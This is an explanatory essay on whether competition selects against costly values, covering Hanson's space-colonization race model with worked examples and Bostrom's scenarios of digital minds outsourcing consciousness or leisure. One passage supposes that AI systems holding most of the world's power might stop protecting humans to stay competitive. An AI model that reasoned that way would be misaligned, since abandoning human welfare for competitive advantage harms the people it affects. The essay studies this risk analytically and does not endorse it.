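# Does competition for resources select against all other values, and would it stop AIs from sparing humans?

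## How competition can change which values survive

According to the value erosion argument, if agents compete for resources and can freely grow or copy themselves, those that care only about growth will come to make up nearly everything in the long run. Agents that also care about other things devote some of their resources to them, while their rivals can put everything into growth. An agent here is anything that pursues goals and can expand or multiply, such as a person, a firm, a state, or an AI system.

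The modern argument goes back to two works. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled a race to colonize space, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether evolution might remove what people value. The term *value erosion* is more recent, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on it takes its definition from a 2020 work by Allan Dafoe, who had in mind countries, companies and autonomous AIs that outcompete others and lock in bad values. In a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the writer Joe Carlsmith described the worry that power wins competitions and is not the same thing as goodness. He listed consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak among the things that might be lost.

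### Selection, fitness and final values

Selection happens when some types become more common because they grow or copy themselves faster than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for it: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Selection requires neither genes nor anyone who intends the outcome. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Before long, the only travelers still moving are those who picked that road by luck, though an observer might credit them with foresight.

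Fitness is how fast a type of agent increases its numbers or resources relative to its rivals. Alchian wrote that in markets, as in races, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." A burden that slows every competitor equally therefore does not change their relative positions.

Fitness also depends on growth compounded over many periods, which can differ from growth in an average period. Suppose one lineage doubles every year, while another alternates between staying the same size and tripling. Both average two offspring per parent, but after ten years the first has 1,024 members and the second has 243. (The encyclopedia's entry on *Fitness*, which uses this example, gives 512 for the first, which is only nine doublings.) A cautious agent that gives up some average growth for steadier growth may therefore grow more in the long run.

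A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. The term follows usage in moral philosophy, where Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe final value as the value a thing has "as an end". For most people friendship is a final value, while money is usually a means to other things.

Suppose two firms start with the same capital, earn 5 percent a year on it and reinvest the profit. One gives a tenth of its profit to a hospital because its owners care about the patients, so its capital grows at 4.5 percent. After a century of continuous compounding, the other firm is 148 times its original size. The donor is 90 times its original size, or 61 percent as large as its rival. But if the gifts attract customers who bring in more than the gifts cost, the donor grows faster than its rival, whether the owners gave out of kindness or calculation. The erosion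 argument therefore applies only to final values whose pursuit uses more resources than it brings in.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews a similar case, using models by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson in which firms grow out of their retained earnings. If prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, the firms that maximize profit grow fastest and eventually dominate. The result weakens when prices can change, because a firm's profitability then depends on which other firms hold the capital. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. Outside investors who like the hospital could also keep funding the donor firm, but its survival would then depend on whether those investors keep their own wealth.

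### The argument in five premises

Written out, the erosion argument runs as follows.

1. Agents differ in their final values.
2. Agents pass their values on to their copies or successors.
3. Acting on some of these values costs growth.
4. Nobody enforces limits on the competition.
5. The process lasts long enough for differences in growth to add up.

Therefore the share of agents with costly values tends to zero.

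The list closely follows Hanson's assumptions about space colonists: varied or changeable values, colonies free to act on them, no enforced property rights in unclaimed territory, and enough time. Each premise can fail, and the following sections test each one.

We can readily assume that values vary. They are passed on less reliably among humans, whose successors often disagree with them, than among digital agents. The researcher Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that an AI system need not age or die, and that its operators could copy it exactly or reset it if its goals drifted. Bostrom agrees that error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate copying mistakes, but doubts that an advanced society could prevent the changes that come from learning, enhancement and contact with others. For a value to spread by selection, the lineages that grow quickly must also be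 the ones that pass it on. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes a population in which some bearers of a trait have many offspring that do not resemble them, while others have few offspring that do. The trait need not spread in such a population. An expansionist AI whose many copies soon lost interest in expansion would be an example.

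Human history is evidence against the premise that holding other values slows growth. Humans evolved under Malthusian competition, in which populations press against the resources that feed them, yet they care about many things. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge concluded that a model in which such competition strips values away must be wrong somewhere. This objection does refute the idea that competition by itself leaves only greed. It is less reassuring about the future, because a taste for friendship or play that helped our ancestors on the savanna may be of no use to a digital worker. Bostrom argues that play, art and love were once adaptive but are not guaranteed to stay so. Whether a value slows growth depends on the surroundings, so the premise has to be checked for each new setting.

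Assadi identifies three conditions that could each in principle stop competitive pressure. A world government might ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong coordination among many states might achieve the same. Or defense might become so much easier than attack that local authorities could ignore their competitors. Present-day societies already survive some choices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they seem to give up some economic strength by doing so. Assadi cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because today's wealth far above subsistence may be temporary.

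The argument also has a gap, because some biological populations satisfy Lewontin's conditions and still keep several types indefinitely. If each type does better when it is rare, the mixture settles at some intermediate level. The argument therefore works only if holding the value slows growth at every population share, including when few agents still hold it. In a market of mostly ruthless traders, for example, the few scrupulous ones might be in great demand as partners. If scruples were a handicap when common but an asset when rare, the share of scrupulous traders would stop falling well before it reached zero.

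### How fast a recurring cost works

A recurring cost is one that an agent pays continually, so that it lowers the agent's growth rate for as long as the agent pays it. Its effect follows from a short calculation. Let one lineage grow at rate g, so that after time t it has multiplied by exp(gt). A second lineage of the same initial size spends a fraction c of its growth on something else. It grows at rate g(1 − c) and multiplies by exp(g(1 − c)t). Dividing the second by the first gives their relative size:

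exp(−gct)

Biologists use the same relation to measure selection in the laboratory. Chevin (2010) explains in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that the ratio between two types changes exponentially when their growth rates are constant and they do not affect one another. The exponential rate equals the difference between their growth rates, which here is gc.

If c is 1 percent, the spender has exp(−1), or about 37 percent, of its rival's size when gt reaches 100. When gt reaches 1,000, it has exp(−10), or about 0.005 percent. If c is a tenth as large, the same decline takes ten times as long. Even a spender that starts a thousand times larger than its rival loses its whole lead by the time gt reaches about 690.

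How long this takes depends on the growth rate, g. At 3 percent a year, roughly the pace of a healthy modern economy, gt reaches 100 after about 3,300 years. If the population doubles every day, it takes 144 days. Bostrom thinks a population of digital minds might double in days or less, because they could copy themselves almost instantly.

Limits on growth also make these numbers less worrying. Over 100 units of gt, the faster lineage grows by a factor of about 10 to the power 43, enough to turn one kilogram of machinery into more mass than the Milky Way. Even colonists who spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to some power of elapsed time, as Bostrom notes, while unchecked copying is exponential. If lineages compete only by expanding into empty territory, there may never be enough time for a 1 percent growth disadvantage to matter much,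 at least under this simple formula.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on what happens once the territory is full. Chevin simulated two types of organism that multiply by 1.08 and 1.09 per generation when there is room. If both types have the same maximum population, selection between them fades to nothing as they approach it, but if the faster type also has a suitably higher maximum, selection continues at full strength. In a society, the equivalent factor is whether resources keep changing hands. Shares stay roughly as they were when the territory filled if owners keep what they have claimed, but if bankruptcy, conquest or death keeps making resources available again, the slower lineage continues to lose share even though total growth is zero.

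The formula also treats c as constant. Assadi observes that rapid technological change interrupts selection, because a practice that brings an advantage at one level of technology may bring none at the next. If technology stagnated for a long time, it would no longer interrupt selection in this way.

### Extinction, a shrinking share, and suppression

When people say that competition will eliminate a value, they may mean that the agents who hold it will die out, that those agents will survive but control a shrinking share of the world, or that they will keep the value but stop acting on it. Writers often don't distinguish these outcomes, although they differ in their causes, how fast they happen and how bad they would be.

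The formula implies only that the spender's share shrinks. A spender growing at 99 percent of its rival's pace is still growing, and the hospital in the example receives more money every year. The spender dies out only if something else happens, such as rivals seizing what it already owns. Bostrom doubts that agents who value more than fitness could hold off such seizures forever. Even if they could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because their competitors would take up space, sunlight and matter that might have served better purposes. That judgment will persuade anyone who cares how the universe as a whole is used, but a shrinking share is much less of a threat to someone who only wants a particular community to flourish.

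Suppression doesn't require any lineage to shrink, so it can happen at once, long before gt reaches 100. Bostrom notes that some agents might survive only by permanently restraining their inclinations, and that powers which foresee defeat may cut back before any rival overtakes them. Suppression is also easier to reverse. Owners who have canceled their gifts but still care about the hospital can start giving again when competition eases.

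The spread of farming shows how these outcomes mix in practice. Early farmers were, by Assadi's account, more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land and so could field more people in a fight over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Archaeologists who found only the resulting farms could not tell how many hunter-gatherers had left no descendants and how many had become farmers against their wishes.

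Humans may one day depend on a value that takes resources to act on. Suppose that AI systems hold most of the world's power, and that one of them cares slightly about people for their own sake. Estimates published since 2023 suggest that, without rivals, it could probably keep humanity alive using a minute fraction of what it controlled. With rivals, it would also have to consider how using those resources affected its competitive position. Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a possible weakness of agents with good values, since a competitor that doesn't protect humans has less to defend. An AI in this position might spare people and fall behind, or it might stop protecting them while still caring about them, even if it would have spared them had it ruled alone.

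## Hanson's 1998 model of a race to colonize space

In a market, an agent whose values use up resources loses share because its rivals' capital compounds faster. In a race for unclaimed territory, it can also lose by arriving second. Hanson modeled this race among colonists who spread from star to star. The universe is old enough for alien civilizations to have crossed it long ago, and he mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of them, rather than which values would survive.

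Astronomers had mostly answered that question by guessing what aliens would want. Michael Papagiannis expected the limits to growth to eliminate material ambition and leave a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations." Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they spread far. These are also selection arguments, but they point in the opposite direction from Hanson's. They concern which civilizations survive at home, while his concerns which colonies reach new territory first.

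Either pressure could be the stronger one. Starling and Forgan (2013), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, simulated a galaxy in which some civilizations look after their home planet and others exhaust it. Without travel between stars, the most careful civilizations outnumbered the most destructive by about five to one, because the destructive ones often wiped themselves out. Once ships could reach a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, destructive civilizations outnumbered careful ones. This is partly a result of the setup, in which only destructive civilizations could send ships to other stars and the most destructive sent the fastest. Still, the simulation illustrates how a type that does badly at home can spread if it colonizes quickly enough.

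### What the model assumes

As in the general erosion argument, Hanson's colonists have varied values, act independently and compete long enough for selection to determine how those at the frontier behave. Their colonies grow at "oases", such as stars, separated by nearly empty space, and each oasis goes to whoever arrives first. He thinks property rights in unclaimed oases would be especially hard to enforce against colonists moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which he finds plausible once physics is well understood and engineers have explored most possible designs.

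Hanson's model relies heavily on the assumption that selection has had enough time to work. When he solves his equations, he gives all colonies the same preferences and technology, on the grounds that selection has already removed the alternatives from the frontier. He therefore describes where the process ends up, but does not track how quickly other values decline.

### How fast the frontier moves

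A seed is whatever colonists send out to start a new colony. It lands at an oasis and builds up resources, R. Each new seed costs C to launch, so the colony can send out R/C of them. Many fail in flight because they break down or hit dust, and A is the number that colonists must launch for one to survive. The average number of surviving seeds per colony, which is the growth per generation, is then

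G = R/(CA)

Colonists can raise R by staying longer at an oasis, C by building faster or sturdier seeds, and A by sending the seeds farther. If x is the distance from one colony to the next, and T is the time from one landing to the next, including the stay and the flight, then the lineage advances at speed x/T. The frontier moves at the greatest x/T for which G is at least 1, because a lineage with fewer than one surviving seed per colony dies out.

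Hanson concludes that G settles at exactly 1 at a stable frontier, meaning that on average one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found a new colony. Suppose instead that each colony at the frontier had two surviving seeds on average. Some colonists could launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still have more than one survivor. Their descendants would pull ahead while growing in number, and would soon become the frontier. Others could do the same, until the average fell to one.

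Under the simple growth formula, two lineages that grow exponentially at slightly different rates may fill the galaxy before the difference matters. But at Hanson's frontier, deaths in flight cancel out the growth at each oasis, so the number of colonies there hardly rises, and selection can continue for as long as there is empty space ahead.

### A worked example

The inputs here are illustrative and do not come from Hanson. Suppose that each colony grows for 500 years and then launches a million seeds, which fly at half the speed of light. About 10 percent of the remaining seeds fail with every light-year, so A = exp(0.1x), with x in light-years. Setting G equal to 1 gives

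x = ln(1,000,000)/0.1 ≈ 138 light-years

The flight takes 276 years and a whole generation takes 776 years. The frontier therefore advances 138 light-years every 776 years, or about 0.178 times the speed of light (0.178c).

A lineage that keeps 10 percent of its resources for other ends, such as art or protecting a nature reserve, launches 900,000 seeds, which can fly about 137 light-years before only one is left. Its speed is 0.177c, about 0.5 percent slower than the leaders. After about 560,000 years and 720 generations, the leaders have traveled 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, and this lineage is about 490 light-years behind.

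| Share of resources kept for other ends | Speed of advance | Distance behind after the leaders travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178c | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.178c | about 47 light-years |
| 10 percent | 0.177c | about 490 light-years |
| 50 percent | 0.172c | about 3,300 light-years |
| 90 percent | 0.158c | about 11,400 light-years |

The loss of speed is small because the range of a flight depends only on the logarithm of the number of seeds. Even colonists who keep nine-tenths of their resources advance at 89 percent of the leaders' speed. The lineage that keeps 10 percent loses less than four years per generation, and luck in flight could hide that handicap for a long time. Eventually, though, its seeds will reach oases that others already hold.

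The lineage could try to keep pace by sending its 900,000 seeds the full 138 light-years. On average only 0.9 seeds per colony would survive, so the lineage would keep its speed but lose a tenth of its colonies each generation. After 100 generations it would have about 27 colonies at the frontier for every million it started with. Even if nobody attacks it, the lineage falls back or dwindles unless it gives up its other goals while the race lasts, as later critics of Hanson proposed.

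### How colonists at the frontier behave

Colonists at the frontier should pay far more for hardy seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate twice as far again. In the worked example, colonists who halved this risk could reach the next oasis with a thousand seeds instead of a million, so they would be willing to pay up to a thousand times as much for each one.

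Hanson finds that they would also have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the moving frontier, because they care about their position relative to it. A gain a thousand years from now is worth as much to them as the same gain today if it reaches them equally close to the frontier. Returns that arrive farther back are worth less to them.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, describes a shorter race in which a group can win by leaving later. Two groups are heading for a destination 200 light-years away. The group with 80 percent of the solar system's resources leaves at once at 83 percent of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The other group can manage only 55 percent and would need about 360 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby space, it can fly fast enough to arrive after 214 years. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years, or for more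 than 40, which gives the first group too large a lead. Competition of this kind selects against using resources for other ends, but it can strongly favor long-term planning.

The same reasoning explains when colonists should leave an oasis. Hanson shows that if losses in flight are constant, the leading colonists do not launch until local growth has begun to slow. As long as a colony is growing faster than its average since landing, waiting another year lengthens the next flight enough to make up for the lost time. In the worked example, growth from one seed's worth of resources to a million seeds' worth averages 2.8 percent a year, so the best time to leave is when growth has fallen to that rate. Hanson suggests that colonists with such preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has sped up over human history, began to slow.

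Chance delays put some colonies behind the leaders, where many of the good oases already have owners. Their colonists have to stay longer at each oasis, and on average each generation falls farther behind. A one-time delay therefore does more harm here than in simple exponential growth, where it sets an agent back by a fixed period.

Some colonists also remain at an oasis after most of its seeds have left. If the launch has reduced local growth, they want to leave as soon as possible. This is because Hanson assumes they have the same values as their ancestors at the front, who would have lost the race if they had stayed to build a lasting civilization.

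### What burns and what is left over

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the commons are resources in space that nobody owns and that go to whoever arrives first. Hanson compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that consumes the kindling, leaves the thick trunks mostly intact and misses an occasional sapling. A reader asked what exactly would burn. In a mailing-list message titled *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) answered that colonists would use up whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for instance, colonists might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets.

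Hanson proposed this to explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for colonists in a hurry, so a wave of colonization could pass and leave the stars shining. He cites a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. He also expects the wave to leave some oases untouched, because as free oases become scarce, more seeds reach ones that are already taken, and at some point sending more is no longer worth it.

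In the model, the chance of landing at a free oasis cannot fall below one divided by the largest number of seeds that an oasis could ever launch. If that number is a million and colonists choose their targets at random, at least about one oasis in a million stays free. At that minimum, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100,000 untouched stars, perhaps enough to explain how observers like us could exist behind a wave, but any given oasis would almost certainly be colonized. The actual share of free oases could be larger, because flight losses make colonists give up sooner. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, used a different kind of simulation that includes battles and also found that dominant civilizations leave large gaps in which small ones can survive.

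Hanson has since explained the silence differently. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) suppose that some civilizations expand very fast and permanently change the appearance of the space they control. Light from such a region would reach an observer only shortly before the colonists did, so the sky would look empty until they had almost arrived. They estimate that these civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. This account is hard to reconcile with the 1998 model, in which a colonization wave leaves behind large regions that look empty.

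The newer model still relies on selection favoring expansion. Hanson and colleagues note that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to move into new territory when they could, though they call these tendencies "hardly iron laws of nature". They add that even if very few civilizations expanded, those few could shape much of the universe. The case for selection at a frontier therefore doesn't depend on whether an earlier wave has already passed Earth.

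### The planet where the wave begins

Hanson's assumptions give little comfort to people who stay home while others race outward, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. Some oases survive untouched because colonists miss them, find too little there that grows quickly, or decide that another attempt isn't worth the effort. None of this protects the planet where the wave begins. The first colonists already live there, so they don't have to travel to reach it, and they know its resources better than those of any other place. If they follow Hanson's rule for when to launch, they will also stay until growth slows, by which time they may have used up much of what made fast growth possible.

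The colonists would not necessarily destroy their home planet, because selection at the frontier takes many generations and would not yet have acted on the first of them. Those first colonists might care about the planet, and the people who stay might have a government able to protect it. There would be no guarantee that colonists would overlook the planet, so its fate would depend on the values and institutions of the people who begin the race.

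### When coordination could still work

The 1998 paper leaves coordination among colonies to future research. Hanson takes up the question in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life a million years from now. He expects life at the frontier to be "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries, but says colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives." The race limits what they can spend on things that do not speed them up, but they can still enjoy the work.

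A strong and stable government could in principle prevent the race. If it kept nearly all colonists to one standard personality for a million years, and each of them worked to stop neighbors and descendants from deviating, they could colonize as slowly as they liked. Hanson says the crucial period begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules, but catching them becomes harder as growth and innovation slow. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, the government could no longer prevent competition.

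If the 1998 result also holds, colonists who want to win the race wait until growth at home slows, which is when the home system begins to lose its power to punish them. A government that wanted to keep control would therefore need rules in place before anyone had a strong reason to leave. This might be politically difficult, because the danger would still look remote.

Cooperation could survive on a smaller scale. Hanson describes "threads" of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending their seeds to the same oases. Threads that do this well would gradually take over more of the frontier. Selection would then favor cooperation that helps colonists expand, but not agreements to leave part of the commons alone.

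### Who would live behind the frontier

Most of the colonized volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so the colonists who remain there matter more for the future as a whole than the leaders. In 1998, Hanson expected few colonists to remain there and thought they would be trying to catch up. In the 2008 chapter, he thinks it likely that a launch will sometimes leave a little capital behind and that some colonists will use it to settle permanently. Even if they stayed at only a few oases, they could later send out seeds to repopulate the surrounding region.

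Hanson says the race selects against leaving anything behind, "though only weakly". In his worked example, a lineage that leaves a thousandth of its resources at every oasis falls less than five light-years behind over 100,000 light-years of travel. He also expects invaders to lose more than they gain, so settlers could keep what they have. The character of the settled regions would then depend for a long time on the passing colonists' habits of staying behind, which Hanson calls "somewhat arbitrary".

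This limits the erosion argument, because a value that is too great a handicap at the frontier might flourish behind it and come to shape most of the colonized universe. But the settlers would descend from colonists who had gone through the race, and the model does not ensure that they would still want what the first colonists wanted. Habits inherited from the race could as easily lead them to build factories as to build good lives. Hanson also allows that long-distance weapons might destroy an oasis with few resources even where conquest was not worthwhile, which would make settlers less secure.

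Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He presents the scenario as a best guess about one part of the future and says he is neither praising nor condemning it.

### How many generations the race would last

The model depends on colonists making many short jumps. Hanson makes this explicit in 2008, when he assumes that nobody can build a seed that travels a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg reject that assumption in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They calculate that 40 small probes per galaxy, traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light, would be enough for one to arrive. With solar collectors around the sun and very lightweight probes, gathering the energy to launch them toward every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours.

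Two or three generations of probes could then reach nearly every star, whereas crossing a single galaxy takes about 720 generations in the worked example. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that colonists would have far less opportunity to evolve toward reckless expansion, and that the original civilization could more easily keep its colonies to a common purpose. Their estimate depends heavily on how much dust lies between galaxies. If there were ten times as many large grains, they say, travel beyond our own group of galaxies would become problematic.

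Rivals who already want to win could run a wasteful race even if colonization takes few generations. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that probes able to gather fuel and copy themselves in flight could overtake probes that stay inactive until they land. Probes competing for speed might then burn much of the reachable universe as fuel. A commenter replied that bringing the gathered matter up to the probe's own speed would take a huge amount of energy and might slow the probe down. The scenario therefore depends on technology whose advantages are very uncertain.

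Sandberg examined the physics and found that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the space that colonists could reach. Burning large amounts makes sense mainly when a flight is so dangerous that it takes vast numbers of probes, or when rivals have hit a common speed limit and launch extra probes to improve their odds of winning. He warns that groups lose the ability to enforce agreements over large distances, so starting with bad rules or none could still lead to major waste. His result weakens the claim that a race must consume most of the commons. It has less bearing on who would own the rest, because in his simplest case the group with more resources reaches every target first.

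### Slower waves

Hanson says the most serious omission in his 1998 paper may be the possibility that slower colonists with different preferences would follow the first wave and live on what it left. He also says that he did not treat uneven space between oases with much care, or model how the values of colonists far behind the front might drift. He adds that technological change and attitudes to risk would matter more at the start of colonization than his model allows.

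Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed. Hanson thinks predictions that ignore later waves might remain reasonable if the second were substantially slower than that. In the worked example, however, colonists who keep 90 percent of their resources for other ends still move at 89 percent of the leaders' speed. If they could live just as well on what the leaders left behind, they would have reached about 70 percent of the leaders' volume at any given time. They probably couldn't, because the first wave would have taken the resources that grow fastest. If poorer resources forced them to spend 1,000 years at each oasis instead of 500, they would reach only about 15 percent of the leaders' volume.

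## Bostrom's 2004 case that evolution may remove what we value

Hanson's colonists lose the values that hinder them as they race through empty space. Bostrom thinks something similar could happen in a crowded society that never leaves home, once people can copy and rebuild their minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he argues against the view that evolution will probably keep going in a good direction, which he calls Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. People who hold this view point out that evolution has led from simple replicators to creatures with minds and language, and that culture and technology have since brought longer lives and greater wealth.

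Bostrom answers that the good record may be luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it starts, before anyone there can wonder about its origin. Everyone who does wonder would still look back on a long history of success, so we can't infer from our own history how common such success is. He spends most of the paper on another objection, that even a trend that was nearly inevitable until now can end when conditions change.

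Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to expect either that evolution will remove what we value or that it will preserve it. If evolution would remove it by default, he thinks people can prevent that only by taking control of their own evolution. His argument is enough to undermine confidence in progress, but he doesn't assign the bad outcome a probability, so the argument leaves open how much people should give up to prevent it.

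### Minds that hand over their work

In a scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload their minds by scanning their brains in fine detail and running models of them on computers, then make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate parts of a mind, or modules, such as the ability to do arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so there is pressure to standardize. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, later a language module, and finally a module to make decisions about its own life and property.

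Each step serves the upload's own goals, so nobody has to be greedy or want the final result. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer to do their own thinking to people who knit their own cardigans. Such uploads may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground to uploads that buy the service. Eventually the economy might consist of modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of them conscious. Most people value corporations and states only for what they do for the humans in them, and these assemblies would contain nobody who could benefit. Bostrom describes the result as a society that might be rich and inventive but would be, in a sense, uninhabited. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

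The process might stop early if the most efficient bundle of abilities is about the size of a human mind. For example, a mathematics module might need to fit a particular language module, and both might need to fit the module that makes decisions. Bostrom allows for this but sees no reason to count on it, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The modules might also be conscious. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that they aren't, but doesn't argue for it. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently capable way of processing information, this society would contain conscious beings, though perhaps very strange ones.

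### Work without rest

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but have no time for anything they enjoy for its own sake. Friendship, games, music and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But in a digital economy, the minds that earn enough to make the most copies of themselves may be those that work nonstop at dull, repetitive tasks, such as "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

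Whatever theory of consciousness is true, this scenario requires that a mind that never plays gets more done than one that sometimes does. This is often false of humans, because tired and miserable people work badly. But an upload's owner might be able to edit out the tiredness, or restart a rested copy whenever the current one got tired.

### Why the present may mislead us

People today have leisure and rising incomes in spite of competition. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which people's inherited desires do not fit the conditions they now live in. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would eventually produce people with a stronger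 wish for children or a dislike of birth control. Culture might raise birth rates sooner. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for about two centuries because people want few children and cannot have them quickly. Uploading could remove both limits, since a copy needs no childhood and a few uploads who like copying themselves would be enough to start rapid population growth. If the number of uploads doubled every day while the economy doubled every month, far faster than any economy has ever grown, average income would fall to about an eighth of 1 percent of its starting level in ten days. A program that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

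Copying would slow down only when incomes had become too low to pay for more copies. An upload that spent a tenth of its income on music might then die because it couldn't pay for the hardware it runs on. The same habit would have slowed growth only a little while the society was rich.

Our Pleistocene ancestors also did much that had no apparent practical use, so disequilibrium does not explain all such behavior. Biologists explain some of it as display that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health, and peahens prefer it. If future minds also need to prove their qualities to one another, play and art might survive as proof.

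Bostrom thinks this is possible but gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mating. Second, proof that takes fewer resources may replace display. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and in future an auditor might be able to inspect a mind directly. Third, display isn't always worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying great amounts of wealth. The second reason is the weakest, since some talents, such as wit, may be hard to verify without a performance. Even so, a mind could perform once for an employer and spend the rest of its life working.

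### Two ways to lose

Bostrom uses *eudaemonic*, from the Greek word for flourishing, to describe agents that keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. Other agents could outcompete them by driving them to extinction or by leaving them with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

He counts both as disasters. Strict property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but more efficient rivals would reach most new resources first.

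A falling share is not always bad, however. Bostrom says the aim should be to maximize the resources eudaemonic agents hold, and that other agents could help by enlarging the total. If property-owning robots without feelings made the world ten times richer and eudaemonic agents kept a fifth of it, those agents would have twice as much as before. Their falling share becomes a loss when the total stops growing, or when the robots take resources that eudaemonic agents could have reached themselves.

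### Why prevention comes too late

Bostrom denies that fitter agents deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, he says, it would have proved fitter, but its victory would not be good. He considers two remedies: preventing agents that care only about fitness from arising, and changing what makes an agent fit.

Careful copying could prevent random errors, but not the changes that come with learning and enhancement. To prevent those too, a society might have to ban experimentation and personal growth, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

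Prevention also fails because some of these agents already exist. Bostrom assumes that at least a few living people would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure to get ahead. Even if only one upload in a billion were of this type, if its copies doubled once more each month than everyone else's, they would make up half the population after 30 months. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people. He would still support narrower measures, such as laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

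### Changing what pays

The alternative is to change the rewards. Laws and customs already help determine which kinds of people and organizations prosper. A ban on outsourcing would be expensive, because modules would do many jobs best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic agents, so that the economy uses modules where they bring the greatest benefit while eudaemonic agents continue to thrive.

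In the earlier example of the two firms, this could mean a 10 percent tax on the profit of the firm that gives nothing to the hospital. The tax would slow that firm's growth from 5 percent a year to 4.5 percent, the same as the donor's, and the gap between them would stop widening. But a firm in a country without the tax would still grow at 5 percent, and over time that country would overtake the one with the tax.

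Selection would then take place among countries instead of firms. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution permanently. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its existence and to control major features of its territory, including taxation. With no outside rivals, a singleton could adopt policies that do not maximize growth.

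Strong defenses might offer another way out, as Assadi suggested. Local authorities could use them to preserve a eudaemonic society on the territory they held. But they would still lose the competition for everything else, so Bostrom would not be satisfied.

### Why markets may not be enough

People who value a eudaemonic life could spend their own money on it, just as people today consume without governments having to tax investment to make them. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending would be enough.

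Theft is one of them. Very powerful agents might seize property in a coup or a series of small raids, or get governments to pass laws that favor them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but since they are less productive, Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain.

Values may also drift. Some eudaemonic agents will change their minds or have descendants who want other things, and their numbers will fall unless at least as many agents change in the opposite direction. If 1 percent of eudaemonic lineages lost their values in each generation and none regained them, about 37 percent would be left after 100 generations, even if those values did not slow growth. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" in which an upload, before altering its own mind, gives a trusted friend or a copy of itself the power to reverse any change that the original upload would have rejected.

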